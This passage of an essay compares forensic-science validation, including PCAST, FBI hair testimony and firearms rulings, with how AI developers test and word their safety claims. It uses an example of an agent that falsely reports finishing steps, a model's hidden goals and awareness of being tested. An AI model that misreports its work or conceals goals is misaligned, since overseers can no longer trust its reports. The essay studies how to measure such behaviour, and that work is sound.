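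The public would also see less than PCAST asked for, because only a summary would be published. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a full report could help an attacker or spoil the test questions. A second evaluator with access to the complete record could do some of the checking that open data would allow.

Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in compulsory evaluation, because it would create demand for evaluation work and their affiliations include an evaluation foundation and other organisations in the field. The credit-rating precedent does not depend on their neutrality, but outsiders should check their assumptions about cost and staffing.

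Laws so far only partly provide for independent repeat testing. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits of catastrophic risk by auditors who are financially independent of them. California has created an official designation for verification organizations but does not require any company to use one. Connecticut is starting a voluntary pilot with up to five such organizations.

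### When two groups test the same model

Outsiders can repeat an AI test in several ways, which provide different evidence. If they rerun the company's tasks with the company's grader and get the same score, they have shown that the company reported its result correctly. The National Academies call this reproducibility, because it uses the original data and code. A matching score doesn't show whether the tasks were too easy. To find out whether the conclusion holds, outsiders need to collect new data on the same question, which the National Academies call replicability.

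Suppose a company finds that its agent files false reports in 1% of office chores, and an outside group finds 8%. Readers could argue endlessly about whom to believe. But if the groups exchange their transcripts, each can apply its own grader to both sets:

| | Flagged by the company's grader | Flagged by the outsiders' grader |
|---|---|---|
| The company's 200 chores | 2 (1%) | 4 (2%) |
| The outsiders' 200 chores | 9 (4.5%) | 16 (8%) |

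Changing the chores raises the rate at least fourfold with either grader, while changing the grader roughly doubles it, so most of the disagreement comes from the chores. The groups can compare both sets of chores with a sample of real work to see which is more realistic, and check the disputed transcripts against the agent's files to see which grader is right.

If the disagreement remains, the groups should report both figures, as PCAST wanted for the two fingerprint studies, because an average of 4.5% would hide the disagreement.

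## Reporting the result to those who must decide

Jurors, regulators and board members usually hear a summary of a study instead of reading it, and the summary can go far beyond what the study showed. FBI hair examiners gave juries overstated summaries for decades.

### What hair examiners told juries

The FBI agreed to review its examiners' old testimony after three men its hair examiners had helped convict were exonerated. By March 2015 it had checked 268 trials in which prosecutors had used an examiner's testimony against the defendant. It found erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96%, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a joint announcement with the FBI and the Justice Department. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death. The reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases, and by then states had executed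 nine of the defendants.

PCAST lists three kinds of error. Some examiners said or implied that a hair could have come from only one person. Some gave a probability that nobody had measured. Others cited how many cases they had worked on and how many matches they had made as evidence that the latest match was right. Of the 28 examiners, 26 made erroneous statements in testimony or reports. The FBI had also taught some of the same flawed language to several hundred state and local examiners.

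The 96% figure measures overstated testimony, not wrong matches. An examiner can overstate the evidence for a correct match. The FBI's 2002 DNA study is better evidence about the matches themselves. In that study, the hairs in 9 of 80 matches (11%, with an upper bound of about 19%) came from different people.

The 2002 study came too late for the trials under review, but in 2016 the Justice Department proposed rules for hair testimony that would still have kept the study's figure from juries. The rules would have let examiners say that a suspect was a possible source of a hair, but not how likely that was. A supporting document cited the study only for the roughly 88% of matches that DNA had supported. PCAST wanted examiners to tell juries about the matches that DNA had not supported.

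### What PCAST wanted witnesses to say

PCAST says that a witness may not claim more accuracy than studies have measured. If a method has a false positive rate of 1 in 50, the witness must not imply that it does better. A firearms examiner would therefore give the jury the false positive rate estimated in the Ames study and the upper bound on that rate. The examiner should also show that the study's samples are relevant to the case, report their own proficiency test results, and disclose any knowledge of the case that might have influenced the conclusion. PCAST ruled out phrases such as "100 percent certain" and "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", the second of which has no agreed meaning in science.

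A report should state how often errors happen, not just that they can. The Justice Department's proposed rules for footwear allowed an examiner to say that a shoe was the source of a print, but not that it was the source "to the exclusion of all other shoes". PCAST pointed out that the two statements are logically equivalent. The department apparently wanted examiners to acknowledge that they might be wrong, but barred them from saying how often, because nobody knew. Catharine Easterly, a District of Columbia appeals judge, wrote that a similar claim about bullets had the same value as "the vision of a psychic".

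By inference, a caveat such as "no evaluation is perfect" in an AI company's report has the same weakness, because it is true of a test that misses 1% of dangerous models and of one that misses 90%.

### How the courts responded

In 2008 a firearms examiner told Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, that his method had an error rate of zero. Rakoff asked how that could be, and the examiner replied that "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted", according to Skene (2018) in *Up to the Courts*.

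Rakoff asked because of *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that made federal judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. Judges were to consider whether anyone had tested the technique, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it was wrong, what standards controlled its use and whether the relevant scientists accepted it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires experts to use reliable methods and apply them reliably.

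For years this changed little in firearms cases. *Judging Firearms Evidence*, by the law professor Brandon Garrett and colleagues, reviews more than 300 American rulings and finds that judges were slow to react because they had a century of precedent for admitting the testimony. More than half of the rulings date from 2009 or later, when lawyers could cite the scientific reviews. Even then, most judges who had doubts about the evidence only limited what the expert could say. In a 2019 murder case in Washington, D.C., for example, the judge allowed the examiner to testify at most that the defendant's gun "cannot be excluded".

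A later case before the same judge involved a different kind of misreporting. The city's crime laboratory had concluded that one gun fired the cartridge cases found at two killings. Prosecutors asked independent examiners to check, and those examiners concluded that there were two guns. The laboratory's own examiners looked again and agreed, but after meeting their managers they reported the result as "inconclusive". An audit found that the managers had tried to conceal the errors. The laboratory lost its accreditation, and the city disbanded the laboratory's firearms unit.

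Since it was amended in December 2023, Rule 702 has required the side that offers an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including the use of reliable methods. The expert's opinion must also stay within what a reliable use of the method can support.

Maryland's highest court had gone further that June in *Abruquah v. State*, a murder case in which an examiner testified that bullets came from the defendant's revolver. *Abruquah and the Uncertain Future of Forensic Feature-Comparison Evidence* (Stuckey, 2025) describes the ruling in detail. The court held that an examiner may say whether the marks on a bullet are consistent with a particular gun, but not that the gun fired it. The court doubted the low error rates in the two Ames studies, partly because the studies had many inconclusive answers. Counting just one type of inconclusive as an error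 would have raised a false positive rate from 0.7% to about 10%.

Justice Gould objected in dissent that nobody had shown that examiners say "inconclusive" in studies merely to avoid mistakes. The majority had a stronger argument that does not depend on how one counts inconclusive answers. Accuracy in the second study differed greatly between Ruger and Beretta pistols, and the gun in this case was a Taurus.

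AFTE, the firearms examiners' professional association, answered the ruling point by point. It denied that its standard is circular, arguing that examiners learn what "sufficient agreement" looks like by comparing marks from the same gun and from different guns. This training could well teach a real skill, but only tests with known answers can show whether it does.

AFTE also argued that the field had met PCAST's test, since several new black-box studies had found low error rates. It quoted PCAST's co-chair, Eric Lander, who had written that a second study "would solve this problem". The examiners had reason to feel that their critics had made the standard stricter. However, PCAST had wanted a study from a separate group, and the best-known new study did not come from one.

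The Maryland court left room for better evidence, but lower courts there have so far been unmoved by it. One considered 19 additional studies and kept the ban, because none of them tested whether examiners would reach the same answers again. Courts in other states disagree with one another:

- A Connecticut judge reviewed 21 newer studies in 2024 and let examiners testify to a "reasonable degree of certainty". The Justice Department forbids its own examiners to use similar phrases.
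- A Colorado appeals court upheld a match in 2025, partly because the examiner had admitted that the conclusion was subjective.
- An Oregon appeals court ruled in 2025 that the state had not shown the method to be scientifically valid.
- In Illinois, one judge excluded all firearms identification evidence in 2023, and another judge vacated the ruling in 2024.

The Colorado reasoning is the oddest. When an examiner admits that a judgment is subjective, the jury still does not know how often such judgments are wrong.

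### Whether softer wording changes a verdict

Judges who limit an expert's wording assume that jurors will notice the difference. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), in *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, tested this on mock jurors, who read a file on a criminal case. The versions differed only in how the firearms examiner worded the conclusion. Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025) quotes the results of one of their studies from an Illinois court ruling:

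| Examiner's conclusion about the defendant's gun | Mock jurors who voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Identified as the source | 47.3% |
| Marks "consistent with" the gun | 47.6% |
| Gun "cannot be excluded" | 32.7% |

The mock jurors treated "consistent with", the wording that Maryland allows, as a match. AFTE had made a related complaint about the *Abruquah* ruling, citing research in which people interpreted the phrase in many different ways when doctors used it. In July 2025, the Illinois judge relied partly on the experiment when he barred an examiner's testimony of a match and allowed only evidence that the cartridge cases were all .40 calibre.

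The phrase "cannot be excluded" did lower the number of guilty votes, as it had in an earlier experiment, *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020). But fewer guilty votes do not prove that jurors understood the evidence better. An examiner who finds the marks too damaged to compare also cannot exclude the gun, so the phrase describes both a strong resemblance and a useless sample. PCAST's remedy, reporting a measured error rate, at least distinguishes between the two.

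Cross-examination may not correct the impression either. It had no effect on verdicts in the 2020 experiment, but in *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence*, Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper (2025) found that it made jurors less certain if the lawyer mentioned criticism of firearms evidence. Real jurors, who watch a witness and then argue with one another, may react differently from people who read a file.

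These experiments concern bullets, but they suggest a simple check for AI companies. Replacing "the model is safe" with "our results are consistent with safety" may not change what readers believe. To find out, a company can give each version to a different group of readers and ask how many failures they would expect in 10,000 uses. If both groups give the same answer, the new wording has made no practical difference.

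### A stalled rule for evidence from machines

Courts also have to decide how to treat expert conclusions that come from a machine. Proposed Rule 707 would cover computer-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (National Law Review, 2025) explains that this evidence would have to meet the same standard as a human expert's testimony. Otherwise a lawyer could submit an AI system's conclusion with no witness to question about its error rate.

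After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the federal committee on evidence rules decided in May 2026 not to advance the proposed rule. In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The evidence committee planned a small conference on the proposal for the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

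LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the Justice Department argued Rule 702 already covers evidence from AI, and that the American Bar Association called the new rule redundant. If they are right, the delay does little harm. But firearms evidence gives reason for doubt, because judges had *Daubert* for well over a decade before many applied it strictly to firearms examiners.

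### How AI companies word their results

No judge screens what an AI company says about its own model. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, criticizes companies for testing narrow tasks and then claiming broad abilities. It cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on graduate exams and Anthropic's claim that Claude had "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". The guide also says people often use GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning.

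OpenAI's wording is better because it at least names the exams, so a reader can look up how people score on them. Anthropic's wording presents a result on test questions as a general ability. Both claims concern old models. Later models may well deserve a stronger description, but a company would still need evidence beyond a question set to support it.

The guide suggests that policymakers ask what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. These questions work equally well for the safety conclusions in a system card, the report a developer publishes about its tests of a new model. In the table below, the conclusions on the left are invented. The evidence in the first row comes from the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the evidence in the second comes from the AuditBench experiments, and the evidence in the third is hypothetical.

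| Conclusion | Evidence | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "The model gives novices no meaningful help with dangerous biology" | In a trial, 4 of 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, and 5 of 76 without it | "The trial found no significant difference. It does not rule out that AI makes success up to 2.6 times as likely" |
| "The model has no hidden goals" | An automated investigator found none | "Our investigator found none. With its best tool, it succeeded in 58% of runs on other models with planted behaviours" |
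| "The model cannot carry out this cyberattack" | It failed in 20 independent attempts | "It failed 20 times with these tools and this time limit. Its success rate could be as high as 14%" |

The wording of a clean result can matter a great deal to a board. Suppose its members think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If the investigator catches 58% of such models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result should lower their estimate only to about 10%. If the report said "The model has no hidden goals," they could take it to mean that the chance is zero.

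Developers sometimes word such findings well. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against misuse for weapons. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but had not established that it was. Readers could tell from this that the tests were inconclusive and the protections were a precaution.

### A model statement for the transcript example

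PCAST's rule can be turned into a template for AI, though this is an inference and all the figures are invented. Suppose the company tests its agent on 200 different office chores and the grader flags two of the reports. The company could then publish the following statement:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | In chores like those tested, at most about 2.6% of the agent's reports say that it completed a step it did not complete. |
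| Result | The grader flagged 2 of 200 reports, cleared 158 and left 40 undecided. An agent that made no false reports would receive 2.4 flags on average, so the true rate could also be zero. |
| Known answers | The company checked the grader on 1,200 other transcripts. For each one, a program had established whether the agent did what it reported. |
| Grader's errors | The grader flagged 12 of 1,000 truthful reports (1.2%, upper bound 1.9%) and 150 of 200 false ones (75%, lower bound 69%). It left 200 truthful and 30 false reports undecided, which count here as not flagged. |
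| Weakest area | In chores of more than 20 steps, the grader flagged 8 of 200 truthful reports (4%, upper bound 7%) and only 60 of 100 false ones (60%, lower bound 51%). |
| Limits | The test covered the March release, in English, with one attempt at each chore, up to 40 steps, and access to files, spreadsheets and a calendar. |
| Blinding | The grader listed the completed steps before it saw the agent's report. It did not know who made the agent or how many flags the agent could receive. |
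| Funding | The company designed, paid for and ran both tests, and fixed the rules in advance. No outside group has repeated them. |
| Not tested | The company did not test email, payments, other languages, insistent users or misleading omissions, or measure how often the agent recognised that it was being tested. |

The 2.6% needs explaining, because the grader flagged only 1% of the reports. Two flags in 200 are compatible with a flag rate of up to about 3.1%. The formula for estimating a base rate from the share of reports flagged then gives

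(3.1% − 1.2%) / (75% − 1.2%) ≈ 2.6%

This calculation assumes that the grader's error rates are exact and that the 200 chores have the same mix of long and short tasks as the 1,200 transcripts. If the grader's sensitivity were 69%, the limit would be about 2.8%.

Most people will read only the first row, so it has to make sense without the others. It should state the limit on the rate and the kind of work to which that limit applies. A sentence like "The agent passed our honesty test" leaves out both.

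### When nobody has established that a test is valid

Even when a complete statement shows that the evidence is poor, the board or regulator must still decide. PCAST advised prosecutors not to offer testimony based on a method without adequate studies. It said that if they had to use one, the expert should tell the court that the evidence was lacking. PCAST was less strict about investigations before trial, which can draw on a wider range of methods. An unproven method may be good enough for deciding where to look next but not for convicting someone.

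Courts and forensic reviewers have tried several responses that, again by inference, could also work for AI. The simplest is to wait. In 2016, after a six-month investigation, the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended a moratorium on bite-mark identifications in criminal trials. A board can similarly hold back a model. Waiting makes most sense when the possible harm is severe and a useful study could be finished soon.

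A decision-maker can also restrict use to what the evidence supports. The Illinois judge did this by allowing testimony about the calibre of the cartridge cases but not about the gun. A company could release its agent for work with files and spreadsheets, and withhold access to payments and email until it had tested the agent on them.

Demanding a study can help too. PCAST observed that courts have helped bring about major improvements by refusing to admit unreliable methods, as in the early days of DNA evidence. But a study is worth the delay only if its result could change the decision. A regulator should say beforehand what result would permit release, for instance an upper bound below 1 in 1,000 on the rate of a particular failure. Otherwise the company can call any result reassuring, and its critics can always ask for another study.

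The remaining option is to take precautions against a danger that nobody has proved. Here the comparison with criminal courts partly fails. Excluding weak evidence from a trial protects the defendant, who would suffer most from a false match. But when a regulator ignores weak evidence that an AI model is dangerous, this protects the company that wants to release it, while other people bear the risk. A regulator who demanded courtroom proof of danger before acting could permit models that nobody had managed to test properly.

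How much evidence is enough depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A jury should then convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. For a precaution that would prevent the harm, the corresponding rule is to act if

probability of harm > cost of the precaution / cost of the harm

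If a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay that prevents it, the delay is worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. Suppose a board first estimates that probability at 0.05%, and a crude test then gives a warning that is three times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. The estimate rises to 0.15%, which justifies the delay, even though evidence this weak would fall far short of supporting a criminal conviction.

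Weak evidence of safety also counts, but it may not change the decision. If the board had started with an estimate of 1%, an equally weak reassuring result would lower it to about 0.3%, and the delay would still be worthwhile.

One objection is that anybody can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough harm. The formula cannot prevent this, since its probabilities and costs are often guesses. Delay can also do harm, for example by holding back a useful medical tool or giving an advantage to a less careful competitor. A precaution is worth less if it reduces the danger without eliminating it. If a six-week delay would prevent only one catastrophe in 50, the threshold in the example rises from 0.1% to 5%.

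These are good reasons to make decision-makers publish their estimates and explain how the harm could occur, but not to ignore a danger until someone has measured it precisely. They also support starting with precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring or access for a limited group of customers. A regulator can give each restriction an expiry date and state what evidence would justify lifting it sooner.
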